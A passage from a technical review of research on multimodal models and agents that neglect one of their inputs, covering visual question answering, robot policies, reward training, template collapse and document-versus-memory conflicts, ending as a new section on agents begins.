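| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on valid images alone raised the overall rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 96.4%. Much of that rise may come from the model learning to answer in a few words without comment, because telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%. The rise also does not show that the model stopped using the images it had, since its accuracy on valid images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%.

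The remedy in the last row pairs each question with a valid image and with *counterfactual* images that call for a refusal. Teaching refusal in general did not work, and neither did using blank images alone, so training has to include the same question with images that do and don't support it. Across 15 trained versions of ten models, a recipe based on these pairs cut the rate of unsupported answers from 45–88% to 3–18%. It also led to needless refusals. One version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest rate of unsupported answers, 3%, but declined 44% of valid images.

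Ahmed and colleagues also tried a loss that rewards a model when the right image makes the answer more likely than wrong images do. A model that ignores images can't minimise this loss, but training with it left unsupported answers near their original level. The researchers had expected this kind of contrast to fall short because it doesn't teach the model what to say when the evidence is missing. The gap in the training data therefore explains these unsupported answers better than the near-minimal loss does. The near-minimal loss shows that a model could neglect its images with little effect on its training loss, and the clearest evidence that something similar happens in practice comes from robots.

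### Robots that infer the task from the scene

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually build one by training a vision-language model further on recorded demonstrations. Many experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. Its four suites are called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

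In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models. Rewording the instructions lowered success rates by 25 percentage points on average, less than almost any other change they made. When they removed the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT, which normally completes about 97% of LIBERO tasks, did about as well on the Object suite as it had with the instruction. When they changed "alphabet soup" to "tomato sauce" in the instruction, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the soup.

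Fei and colleagues' claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely is stronger than their results support. Rewording the instructions lowered the older OpenVLA model's score by 50 points, and they report a significant drop on the Long suite when OpenVLA-OFT had no instruction.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, asked how much a model can achieve if it never receives instructions, even in training. On 24 household tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, their vision-only model succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for the model with language. On LIBERO the result depended on the suite:

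| LIBERO suite | Does the scene reveal the task? | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Yes | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | Yes | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | Yes | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | No, ten tasks share one scene | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The 9.8% is about what a robot would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound. For instruction ℓ, action a and view v,

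I(ℓ;a|v) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

If the scene reveals the instruction, the right-hand side is zero, so the instruction can add nothing. But the vision-only models, like the text-only models of Srikanth and Rudinger, show only that one input is sufficient. A policy that receives both the scene and the instruction might still use both.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tests this directly by keeping each scene as it was and giving OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for a different task that was possible in it. On Goal, the policy completed the new task 97% of the time. On Object, it did so at most 1% of the time and almost always completed the scene's usual task. The same architecture therefore follows instructions only where they are needed to identify the task.

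π0.5 was less clear-cut. On Goal it also obeyed 97% of swapped instructions, but on Object it completed the requested task 28% of the time, the scene's usual task 30%, and neither 42%. A redundant instruction can thus keep some influence, enough to disrupt the usual behaviour but too little to replace it reliably.

### Which channel a model neglects

Visual question-answering models tend to neglect the image, while robot models tend to neglect the instruction. Each type of model needs one input for nearly everything it does and can often do without the other. A question-answering model has to read the question to produce any sensible answer, and the question often narrows the answer down. A robot model has to track the arm and the objects at every step, and Fei and colleagues found that blacking out all the cameras reduced success to nearly zero. The instruction only selects the task. With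 ten equally likely tasks, that takes at most 3.3 bits per run, and none if the scene already shows which task it is.

The structure of robot data adds to this imbalance. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, point out that one demonstration can contain hundreds or thousands of images with matching actions but usually has only one instruction. The model divides each input into pieces called tokens, and image tokens often outnumber instruction tokens by ten or a hundred to one.

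Lin and colleagues trained a policy on short movements such as raising or lowering the hand, then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's position fixed. With the usual image, the robot moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases. This fell to 63% without an image, where chance is 50%, and to 35% with an image from the opposite movement, so that image was making the policy more likely to move against its instruction.

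Still, robot policies don't always rely on visual cues over instructions. Xie and Alanwar added a coloured square to the corner of every training image for the Goal suite, using a different colour for each task, so the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. After 15,005 training steps, when the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy still followed the instruction 92% of the time, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. When they made the instruction unreadable, the policy completed the task indicated by the square only 7% to 8% of the time.

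They attribute this to the pretrained model's existing ability to use the instruction to fit the demonstrations, which left little error from which to learn the square. In the Object suite, by contrast, the model's vision system already represents the layout well. The square may also have been hard to learn with such light fine-tuning. Either way, the experiment shows that one input channel can make another redundant without replacing it.

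The starting model also affects how often a policy follows the shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues trained several robot models on the same demonstrations of two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then tested them on each instruction with the other task's angle. π0 and π0.5 attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% and 100% of these tests. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never did, but it completed only 10% of the instructed tasks. When SmolVLA used an earlier version of its vision-language model, it followed the camera angle in 45% of tests on average.

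### Scene shortcuts and instruction shortcuts

A robot that changes its behaviour when the instruction changes may still ignore the scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this by separating two shortcuts in six robot models.

In the first test, the requested object swapped places with another object and the instruction stayed the same. Five of the six models closed the gripper where the requested object had stood during training in 796 of 800 runs, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. This test can't show whether the models relied on the scene or the instruction when they moved to the old position, because both indicate it.

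A second test kept the scene but requested a different object in it, one that was in a different position than in its own demonstrations. The arm could now go to three different places. With a *scene shortcut*, it goes to the scene's usual target. With an *instruction shortcut*, it goes to where the requested object was in its demonstrations. A robot that finds the object in the image goes to the object's current position.

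| Model | Usual target of the scene | Old place of the requested object | The requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

SmolVLA resisted the camera-angle shortcut in Gerigk and colleagues' tests but followed the scene here, so susceptibility to shortcuts depends on the cue and the training tasks as well as the model.

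The last three models would pass a simple test of whether the instruction affects the action, because a new instruction sends the arm somewhere else. But they do not use the object's current position. A model with an instruction shortcut maps the instruction to a memorized location, which was always correct during training.

### Evidence that the robot registers and overrides

After an object moved, π0.5's arm still went mostly to the old place, even though the model attended to the object in its new one. Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from the words naming an object to each part of the camera image. In π0.5, the moved object received 6.4 times as much attention as the average part of the image when the words named it, and 1.3 times as much when they named another object. In the four other models they measured, the object received between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average from its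 own name.

Since attention alone doesn't show that a signal affects the action, they used attention knockout on two routes by which the instruction can reach the part of the network that plans movements. On the *grounding pathway*, the image tokens read the instruction, which marks the named object, and the movement planner then reads the image. On the *direct pathway*, the planner reads the instruction itself. Blocking either route leaves the image and the words unchanged. They repeated the moved-object test 200 times with each route blocked:

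| Route blocked in π0.5 | Gripper closed on the moved object | Gripper closed at its old place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The strict count in the first column leaves out two tasks in which the moved object stood at another task's usual place, because the arm might have found it there by accident. The number of completed tasks can therefore be higher than this count.

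Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated all 29 successes, but it would have made no difference if π0.5 had not used the object's new position. General damage to the network could also cause such a drop, but it would hardly explain why blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the number of successes. The model encoded the new position and used it, but the remembered position usually had more influence.

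The experimenters also tested what the direct pathway carries. In an orange juice task, they gave the movement planner the instruction for a different object and blocked all instructions from reaching the image tokens. The arm went to the other object's old location in all 50 runs, compared with 30 when the planner received no instruction.

None of this appears in the original scenes. With the direct pathway blocked, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 runs, because the object's current and remembered locations were the same. Training in those scenes did little to make the network rely on one rather than the other.

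π0 makes the same error for what seems to be a different reason. Its attention does not follow the moved object, and blocking either pathway produced no reaches to it under the strict count. Even within π0.5, the cause varies by object. The name "BBQ sauce" draws little attention to the bottle, and strengthening the grounding pathway doesn't help the robot find it. An engineer who saw only the arm going to the wrong place could not tell whether the model needed to learn to locate the object or to give more weight to a location it already had.

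### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the shortcut fails. LIBERO's Goal suite does this for instructions by keeping the scene the same while changing the instruction and the correct action. But a policy trained on such data may still ignore instructions in other scenes. Xie and Alanwar tested a single policy trained on both the Goal and Object suites, and it followed swapped instructions 98% of the time on Goal and 0% on Object. The contrasting examples therefore need to cover the situations in which the robot should follow instructions.

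Lian and colleagues instead change what training rewards. Their method favors actions that reveal more about the instruction than the scene does, by increasing

log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v)

On four tasks in simulated scenes unlike the training data, this raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. The method still needs some ambiguity in the data, because if the scene reveals the instruction, p(ℓ|v) is close to 1 and no action can increase the difference much above zero.

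Gerigk and colleagues try to make the visual shortcut harder to use with a method they call *task scrubbing*. They train a small classifier to predict the task from the image features, while training the vision part of the model to change those features so that the prediction fails. In the camera-angle tests, task scrubbing cut π0's shortcut attempts from 99% to 0% and raised its success on the instructed task from 0% to 48%, with almost no drop in success on the original combinations. For π0.5, it failed in one of three training runs, and average success on the original combinations fell from 66% to 45%.

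On a physical robot, one SmolVLA variant followed the colour of a cup and its background in every conflicting test before scrubbing and in none afterwards. The comparison used one training run per version.

After training with scrubbing, fresh probes could still recover the task from the image features, so the model still encodes the cue but no longer acts on it. Penalising attention to the image worked less well, and left π0 taking the shortcut in 68% of tests. Scrubbing is hard to apply to an unknown shortcut because Gerigk and colleagues chose its strength partly by its results on the conflicting combinations, and an engineer can't run that check without knowing which cue the robot relies on.

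Lin and colleagues removed the images for part of the training. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short segments, described each movement in words, and trained the model to produce the movement from the description and the robot's own position. Compared with no pretraining, pretraining on a mix of these segments and ordinary demonstrations raised success by 17.8 points on one simulated benchmark, 3.4 points on LIBERO and 45 points on physical tasks. Some of that gain comes from pretraining of any kind, though the segments alone helped more than ordinary demonstrations alone. The segments also teach the model what words like "lower" and "left" mean, but not how to locate objects.

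For π0.5, Zhang and colleagues found a correction that needs no further training. At each step in generating a movement, they compute the model's output v normally and again with each pathway blocked. The differences give the grounding effect g and the direct effect d, and the robot then uses

corrected output = v + 5g − d

On the moved-object tasks, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. Each decision took about 50% longer.

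A rival method strengthens the effect of the instruction as a whole. On the alphabet soup task, π0.5 reached the soup in only 5 of 50 runs with this method, down from 21. The arm usually went to the butter, which now stood where the soup had been.

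## What further training does to a model's use of its input

Researchers found most of the shortcuts described so far by testing models once, after training. A single test can't show whether further training would have made the model use the neglected input more or less. Finding out requires repeating the test at several points during training, or comparing models that differ only in their training.

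Many of the experiments below use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model samples several answers to a question, a program checks each one against the known answer, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The usual algorithm is GRPO. Because the reward depends only on the answer, a lucky guess from the question gets the same reward as a correct answer worked out from the image. Most of the models are small and open, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for the much larger leading systems.

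### A video model that stops depending on frame order

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos and tested copies saved throughout the run on 640 five-option questions about the order or progress of events. Xu asked each question twice, once with the original video and once with its frames in random order, and recorded the share of answers that stayed the same.

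This share was between 0.75 and 0.78 for about the first 16 training steps, rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, and then levelled off at about 0.91. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

The rise in the share of answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled shows that answers came to depend less on frame order, but not necessarily less on the video. Three quarters of the answers already stayed the same before the rise, so a single frame may be enough for many of these questions. A model that got better at reading single frames would also change its answers less often.

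Xu then added a penalty to the reward:

reward = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct, f is 1 if it is in the required format, and h is 1 if the answer is correct and the model gives the same answer for the shuffled video. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty lowered the plateau, but it also lowered accuracy:

| λ | Same answer after shuffling | Correct on the original video | Correct, and same after shuffling | Correct, but different after shuffling |
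|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Xu interprets the result as the penalty removing accuracy that the shortcut had inflated. The reward formula suggests another explanation. At λ = 1, a correct, well-formatted answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.1. The penalty therefore rewards wrong answers over correct ones on questions that can be answered from a single frame. The model could also score well on the test by changing its answer whenever the frames look out of order, because the penalty and the test use the same kind of shuffle.

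To test whether timing matters, Xu took copies of the unpenalised model from three points in training and trained each for 50 more steps with λ = 1. The share of unchanged answers fell to 0.60 in the copy from before the rise, ended between 0.74 and 0.78 in the copy from the middle of the rise, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 in the copy from after the rise. Part of this difference reflects where each copy started.

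Another of Xu's runs had the same penalty from the first step, yet the share climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. This result fits poorly with the idea that an early penalty prevents the shortcut, but it shows that training can reverse the shortcut. Xu tested only one model, with a single run for each penalty and each starting point, so the advantage of early intervention is still uncertain.

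### Gains without images and losses with them

To study what a vision-language model learns from its training images, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems for 100 steps with either the real diagram, a text description of it, no image, or a plain gray canvas. Before this training, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems with their diagrams and 6.8% without any image.

| Shown during training | Gain when tested with real diagrams | Gain when tested with no image |
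|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | +23.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Text description | +17.1 points | +3.7 points |
| No image | +13.7 points | +4.4 points |
| Gray canvas | +12.5 points | +3.2 points |

Training on gray canvases improved models about half as much as training on real diagrams, and 78% as much in a 7-billion-parameter model. Better formatting can't explain this, because the proportion was about the same on questions for which the untrained model already gave a readable answer. The models trained on gray canvases needed real diagrams at test time to show most of their improvement, so training without diagrams had made them better at solving problems with diagrams.

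Because of these *blind gains*, a rising score on an image benchmark is weak evidence that a model has learned to see better. The gains also aren't evidence that the model ignores its images. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) concludes from tests with blank images that rewarding correct answers encourages models to ignore what they see, but those tests can't show that on their own.

Longer training did cause a loss. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for 400 steps with real diagrams, this time updating the image encoder as well. In two runs, accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Pair accuracy on plots with named points, which requires a correct answer for both versions of an edited picture, rose slightly at first and then fell to 0.407 and 0.413, below the untrained model's 0.455. This drop is modest, at 25 to 29 of the 600 pairs, but it could not be detected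 from the benchmark scores.

The training images probably did not cause the loss. Three models trained on gray canvases each lost 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and they lost mostly the same ones. All three were wrong on 40 of the plots in these pairs, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. Training the 7B model on real diagrams raised its pair accuracy by 3.5 points, so the loss does not occur at every model size.

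Ye and colleagues then built training tasks that a model can't solve without looking at the image, such as reading a coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. They trained a fresh 7B model on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on plots with 20. Its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Training on gray canvases for 30 steps produced almost none of this gain. The 7B model hadn't previously lost accuracy, so the result shows how to build the skill but not that training can restore it.

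The size of the gain depended on the training tasks. When the experimenters kept the images but added a caption from which the model could work out the answer, the gain after 30 steps fell from 32.3 points to 12.0, although the model earned nearly full reward either way. When they trained on a mixture of one third new tasks and two thirds ordinary ones, the model kept over 80% of the gain. The mixture also left accuracy on ordinary image questions roughly unchanged, whereas training on the new tasks alone lowered it from 50.9% to 41.9%.

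### Reward training that improved perception

Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, found that reward training generally helped models read diagrams. They used a benchmark of 926 geometry problems, each with a text version that states all the facts and short questions about single facts in the diagram, such as which angle measures 50 degrees. They compared released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with the models they started from. All the reward-trained models got better at reading single facts, but models that had only learned to imitate worked solutions to image problems did not.

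Reward training also made answers more consistent when diagrams were redrawn, for example by flipping the figure or relabelling its points, while imitation training on image problems made them less consistent. Redrawing does not change the correct answer, so an unchanged answer is a good sign here. A model that ignored diagrams would also be perfectly consistent, but it would do badly on these problems because the questions omit facts that the diagram supplies. The comparison's main weakness is that the released models also differ in their training data and settings.

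Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) removed that weakness in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* by starting every run from the same 3B model. They trained it to play four games from pictures, including Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and FrozenLake (crossing ice without falling into holes). After 150 steps of reward training, its success rate on FrozenLake rose from 16% to 78%. Its accuracy on questions about still pictures from the games, such as how many holes there are, also rose by up to about 11 percentage points. Training on 2,400 expert games per environment did not improve these answers.

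The model seems to improve by using the image better. Probes on the image encoder's output recovered the relevant facts about as well after training as before. In the middle of the language part of the network, probe accuracy on Sokoban rose from 48% to as much as 64%. The average attention on a piece of the image rose only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36 times the average over all input. But artificially raising attention to images in the model before training reproduced part of the improvement, so the increase in attention probably contributes.

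These results are consistent with the losses in other models. In the games, the picture shows where the holes and boxes are, so an agent that ignored it would earn little reward, as in Ye and colleagues' plots. Chung and colleagues' models learned from more varied data, and it is harder to tell how often they needed to look at the images.

### Training that leaves the wrong input in charge

Further training can also leave an existing shortcut in place. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied models that take both images and sound and asked them questions such as "Is there a cello sound?" They took two clips with different right answers and combined each clip's image with each clip's sound. In all four combinations, they measured how strongly the model favored one answer over the other. Let E_A be the average change in this preference from swapping the sound, and E_V the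 average change from swapping the image. Their index of the shortcut is

|E_V| ÷ (|E_A| + |E_V|)

For a question about sound, the image's share of the combined influence of image and sound on the answer should be 0. In two families of models it was close to one half, so the image mattered about as much as the sound. It stayed near that level through both supervised and reward training. Rewards from a second model that judged the reasoning were meant to encourage use of the right input, but they increased the effect of the image.

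In ordinary clips, a visible cello usually comes with the sound of a cello, so answering from the image earns full reward. Ma and Lin therefore trained a model on the swapped clips, where the sound determined the right answer to every question about sound. This cut the index by 59.9%, and the improvement lasted through later reward training. The model's answers also followed the sound more often when sound and image disagreed, an increase of 13.7 points.

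### Reasoning that would fit any prompt

Language agents usually write out reasoning before each action, and that reasoning can also stop depending on the input. An agent playing Sokoban might write that it should check where the box is and move carefully towards the target, varying the words each time but never mentioning anything specific to the current puzzle. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this *template collapse* in *RAGEN-2*.

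Let X be everything the agent has in front of it before it reasons, and Z the reasoning it writes. The total variety of its reasoning, the entropy H(Z), splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the agent's reasoning Z varies with the prompt X. The conditional entropy H(Z|X) measures how much the reasoning varies when the agent is given the same prompt repeatedly. Researchers often monitor H(Z|X) during training, because a sudden drop can mean that the agent has become stuck on one response. In template collapse, H(Z|X) stays high while I(X;Z) falls towards zero, so monitoring H(Z|X) doesn't detect it.

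Nobody can compute I(X;Z) exactly for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it by *cross-scoring*. They take the reasoning that the agent wrote for each prompt in a batch and ask how probable the same text would have been under every other prompt. Here are invented probabilities for two agents and three prompts:

| Reasoning written for | Responsive agent: prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Collapsed agent: prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
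|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The simpler of their two main measures, *retrieval accuracy*, is the share of texts that are more probable under the prompt that produced them than under any other. The responsive agent scores 3 out of 3, and the collapsed agent scores 1 out of 3, which is chance.

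The other measure compares a text's probability under its own prompt with its average probability under all the prompts:

estimate = average of [ log p(text | own prompt) − log (average of p(text | prompt) over all prompts) ]

For the responsive agent, each text has probability 0.40 under its own prompt and 0.167 on average, so the estimate is log₂(0.40 ÷ 0.167), or 1.26 bits. The maximum with three prompts is 1.58 bits. For the collapsed agent, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the estimate is about 0.

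The conditional entropy, estimated from the same table as the average of −log₂ p(text | own prompt), is 1.32 bits for the responsive agent and 2.32 bits for the collapsed one. Anyone who monitored only this number would think the collapsed agent was healthier. With real texts, the researchers also divide each logarithm by the text's length and smooth the results over training.

The experiments covered seven tasks, including Sokoban, FrozenLake, mathematics and web shopping, and mostly used a 3B model. Without any remedy, retrieval accuracy fell well before task performance did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

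A correlation of +0.39 is useful for a warning signal but far from decisive. In one Sokoban experiment, updating the agent only on its best and worst attempts at each puzzle raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual-information estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20. The estimate can also overstate how much the agent uses its input, because it measures how well the reasoning identifies its prompt, not whether the action depends on the reasoning or the prompt. An agent that copied the box positions into its reasoning and then made the same moves every time would score well.

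### Rewards that no longer vary

Wang, Gui and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which all the agent's attempts earn about the same reward. Suppose the agent makes G attempts at a prompt x and attempt g earns R_g. Its advantage A_g is R_g minus the average reward of the group. The part of the update that comes from the task is

g_task(x) = (1/G) Σ A_g ∇ log π(attempt g | x)

where ∇ log π is the direction in which to adjust the network to make that attempt more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

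|g_task(x)| ≤ C √Var(R|x)

where C depends on the typical size of those directions. If every attempt earns the same reward, the variance is zero and the task contributes nothing.

But training usually also includes two *regularizers*, which don't depend on reward. A KL penalty keeps the network close to a reference version, and an entropy bonus encourages variety. When rewards don't vary on a prompt, only the regularizers affect training on it. Wang, Gui and colleagues argue that the regularizers gradually erase differences in reasoning between prompts because they act on all reasoning alike.

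This would mean that success leads to collapse. If an agent solves a puzzle 99% of the time, 16 attempts will all succeed in 85% of cases, and the agent then learns nothing from the puzzle. It also learns nothing when every attempt fails, so an agent that is still bad at a task is at risk too.

To test the argument, the researchers sorted prompts by how much their rewards varied. The task's part of the update grew with the variance, while the regularizers' part stayed about the same. They also trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts. The agent trained on the quarter with the most varied rewards succeeded 21.1% of the time and had a mutual-information estimate of 0.95, while the one trained on the quarter with the least varied rewards reached 11.0% and 0.73.

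These experiments provide stronger support for the claim that varied rewards help than for the claim that regularizers erase the differences between prompts. An update's size doesn't show its direction. A KL penalty compares the agent with a reference model that receives the same prompt, so if the reference model's reasoning depends on the prompt, the penalty should help preserve that dependence. The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause of any such erasure, since it flattens the agent's choices on every prompt. Without the untrained agent's score, the comparison between quarters also can't distinguish prompts that erase dependence from prompts that fail to build it.

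High reward does not always stop useful learning either. Ye and colleagues' plot-reading model, also trained with a KL penalty, earned more than 97% of the reward by step 13 but kept getting better at finding points in new plots until about step 75. The few questions it still got wrong may have been enough to keep it learning, since each one required looking at the plot.

### Training only where rewards vary

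The remedy in *RAGEN-2* is to drop the prompts whose rewards hardly vary. After the agent attempts every prompt, the method ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps them from the top of the list until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the total is 16, and the first four are enough to reach the required 14.4.

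With the 3B model and PPO, filtering raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks by 6.9 points. The average rose for every algorithm, model size and input type tested, though some single tasks got slightly worse. In a separate Sokoban comparison, filtering also raised the mutual-information estimate from 0.83 to 1.80. Each training step took 26% to 41% less time because the network had fewer attempts to learn from.

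Filtering helps less when reward variance is a poor guide to which prompts are useful. In one FrozenLake experiment, the ice was made more slippery so that moves went astray more often. The advantage of filtering disappeared once 80% or more of the outcome was random, because rewards then varied by luck. In another FrozenLake setting, all the prompts had similar variance, so filtering mostly threw away useful data, and success fell by 5 points.

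### Supplied documents against remembered facts

A language model asked to answer from a document can instead answer from what it remembers from earlier training. After the initial training, developers usually give the model *instruction tuning*, in which it learns from examples of requests and good responses. Many of these examples include a document to work from, so one would expect tuning to make models rely on documents more.

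In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that further training increases a model's use of its input only at first. They gave models documents that contradict well-known facts and measured how often the answers followed the documents. As they tuned Llama2-7B on a common dataset, this share rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. It peaked well before the end of the first pass through the training data, while scores on ordinary benchmarks kept rising long after. They saw the same pattern with two other models and two other datasets.

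The decline remained when the researchers removed training facts that overlapped with the test, and when they tuned only on examples that came with a document, so neither the overlap nor the examples without documents explain it. The explanation they favor distinguishes between examples where the model needs the document and examples it can answer from memory. For instance, the model needs a document stating that Emmy loved playing the violin to answer what Emmy played, but it can answer the same question about Einstein from memory.

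Early in tuning, the model does badly on questions like the one about Emmy, so these questions dominate the updates and push it towards using the document. Once it has learned to answer them, most of the remaining error is on questions like the one about Einstein, and the model can reduce that error by relying on memory. Goyal and colleagues derive this sequence mathematically for a single-layer network. They also find that attention to the document rises and then falls in larger networks, but they don't claim that this causes the change in answers.

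A common remedy is to add training examples whose documents contradict what the model remembers. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses it for systems that answer from retrieved documents. But Goyal and colleagues found that it helped only on tasks similar to the added examples. For instance, training on altered question-answering documents did not help models follow an instruction to end a famous saying with the wrong word.

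Some of the drop in a model's reliance on its input depends on how that input is formatted. *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on finding a sentence hidden in a long text, and most did worse after instruction tuning. Without the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, the tuned models recovered most of the loss and sometimes beat the originals. They could still find the sentence, but did so less often when the text was marked as a user's message.

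The effect was small in some models. Llama-2-13B, for example, recovered 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. Artificially increasing attention to the user's text raised recovery with the markers to 93.8%, but slightly worsened performance on a task that required arithmetic on the text. The researchers' remedy is to add a special token to training requests that depend on their context, so that users can later include the token when they want the model to rely on a document.

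### Short falsehoods and convincing passages

Following a document is not always right, and the documents in these tests contained false statements. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, presented the same falsehoods in two ways. In the short version, one sentence states that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and the model then has to complete a sentence about which sport Messi plays. In the long version, a passage adds made-up supporting detail, such as Messi's selection by an NBA team. They compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning:

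| Model | Follows the short falsehood, before → after tuning | Follows the passage, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Tuning therefore made the models much more likely to reject a bare claim, but it did little to protect them from a well-written false passage. Rejecting an unsupported claim about Messi is sensible, but the same tendency would do harm if the claim reported a real change after the model's training.

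The two versions differ in more than persuasiveness. The passage repeats the false answer several times and ends with an explicit question, and either could make the model more likely to follow it. The shift towards memory also appeared when the experimenters left out the chat markers, so the markers are not its only cause.

These results are compatible with the rise and fall that Goyal and colleagues saw, because Pandere and colleagues tested each model only before and after tuning and would have missed a peak in between. They also found that largely the same attention heads, which are small components that move information between words, determined whether a model used the document or its memory before and after tuning, so tuning seems to adjust existing mechanisms. Switching off five of the heads that favor the document cut the untuned Gemma model's rate of following short falsehoods by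 83 percentage points, while switching off five random heads from the same part of the network had almost no effect. A tuned model that falls back on memory therefore probably still has the components needed to use the document.

### Predicting the direction

Further training can make a model depend less on an input, more on it, or about the same amount. Neither the amount of optimization nor the choice between supervised and reward training determines which on its own. Dependence tends to fall when the model can get most of the remaining reward by using other inputs or memory. This is a particular risk late in training, when the model has already learned the examples that do need the input. When the inputs nearly always agree, as with the sight and sound of a cello, training can leave the model's relative dependence on each about the same. Dependence rises when correct answers require the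 input and the model succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts but not every time.

Ye and colleagues check the last of these conditions before training. They sample 16 answers to each question with its image and 16 without. They count a question as useful if the image makes success more likely and the model gets some but not all of the 16 answers with the image right. In their set of plots, 92.9% of questions met both requirements, and without images the model answered correctly 0.3% of the time.

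Such a check describes the model only at the start of training. A question that teaches a model to use its input may stop doing so once the model always answers it correctly, so a developer would need to repeat the check on copies saved during training. In Xu's video model, the main change took place in about eight steps, so checking copies saved every hundred steps would have missed it.

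## Agents that read evidence and do not act on it

A language agent works in a loop. The language model reads the task and writes an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. A program around the model runs the command and adds the result to the transcript, and the model reads the transcript again before it writes the next action. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe the agent's state at step t as the task P plus the history h_t of earlier actions and observations. One turn of the loop is then

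a_t ~ π(· | P, h_t), after which h_{t+1} = h_t + a_t + o_t

where a_t is the action and o_t is the observation that comes back.

Nothing in the loop forces the next action to depend on the observation o_t. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) points out that the model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, so an observation changes only the text that the model conditions on. The model can still give the same output for many different inputs. If training has given it a strong tendency to continue its plan, it may write the same next command whether or not a file listing contains something remarkable. Template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning would fit any prompt, is one form of this.

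### Planted solutions

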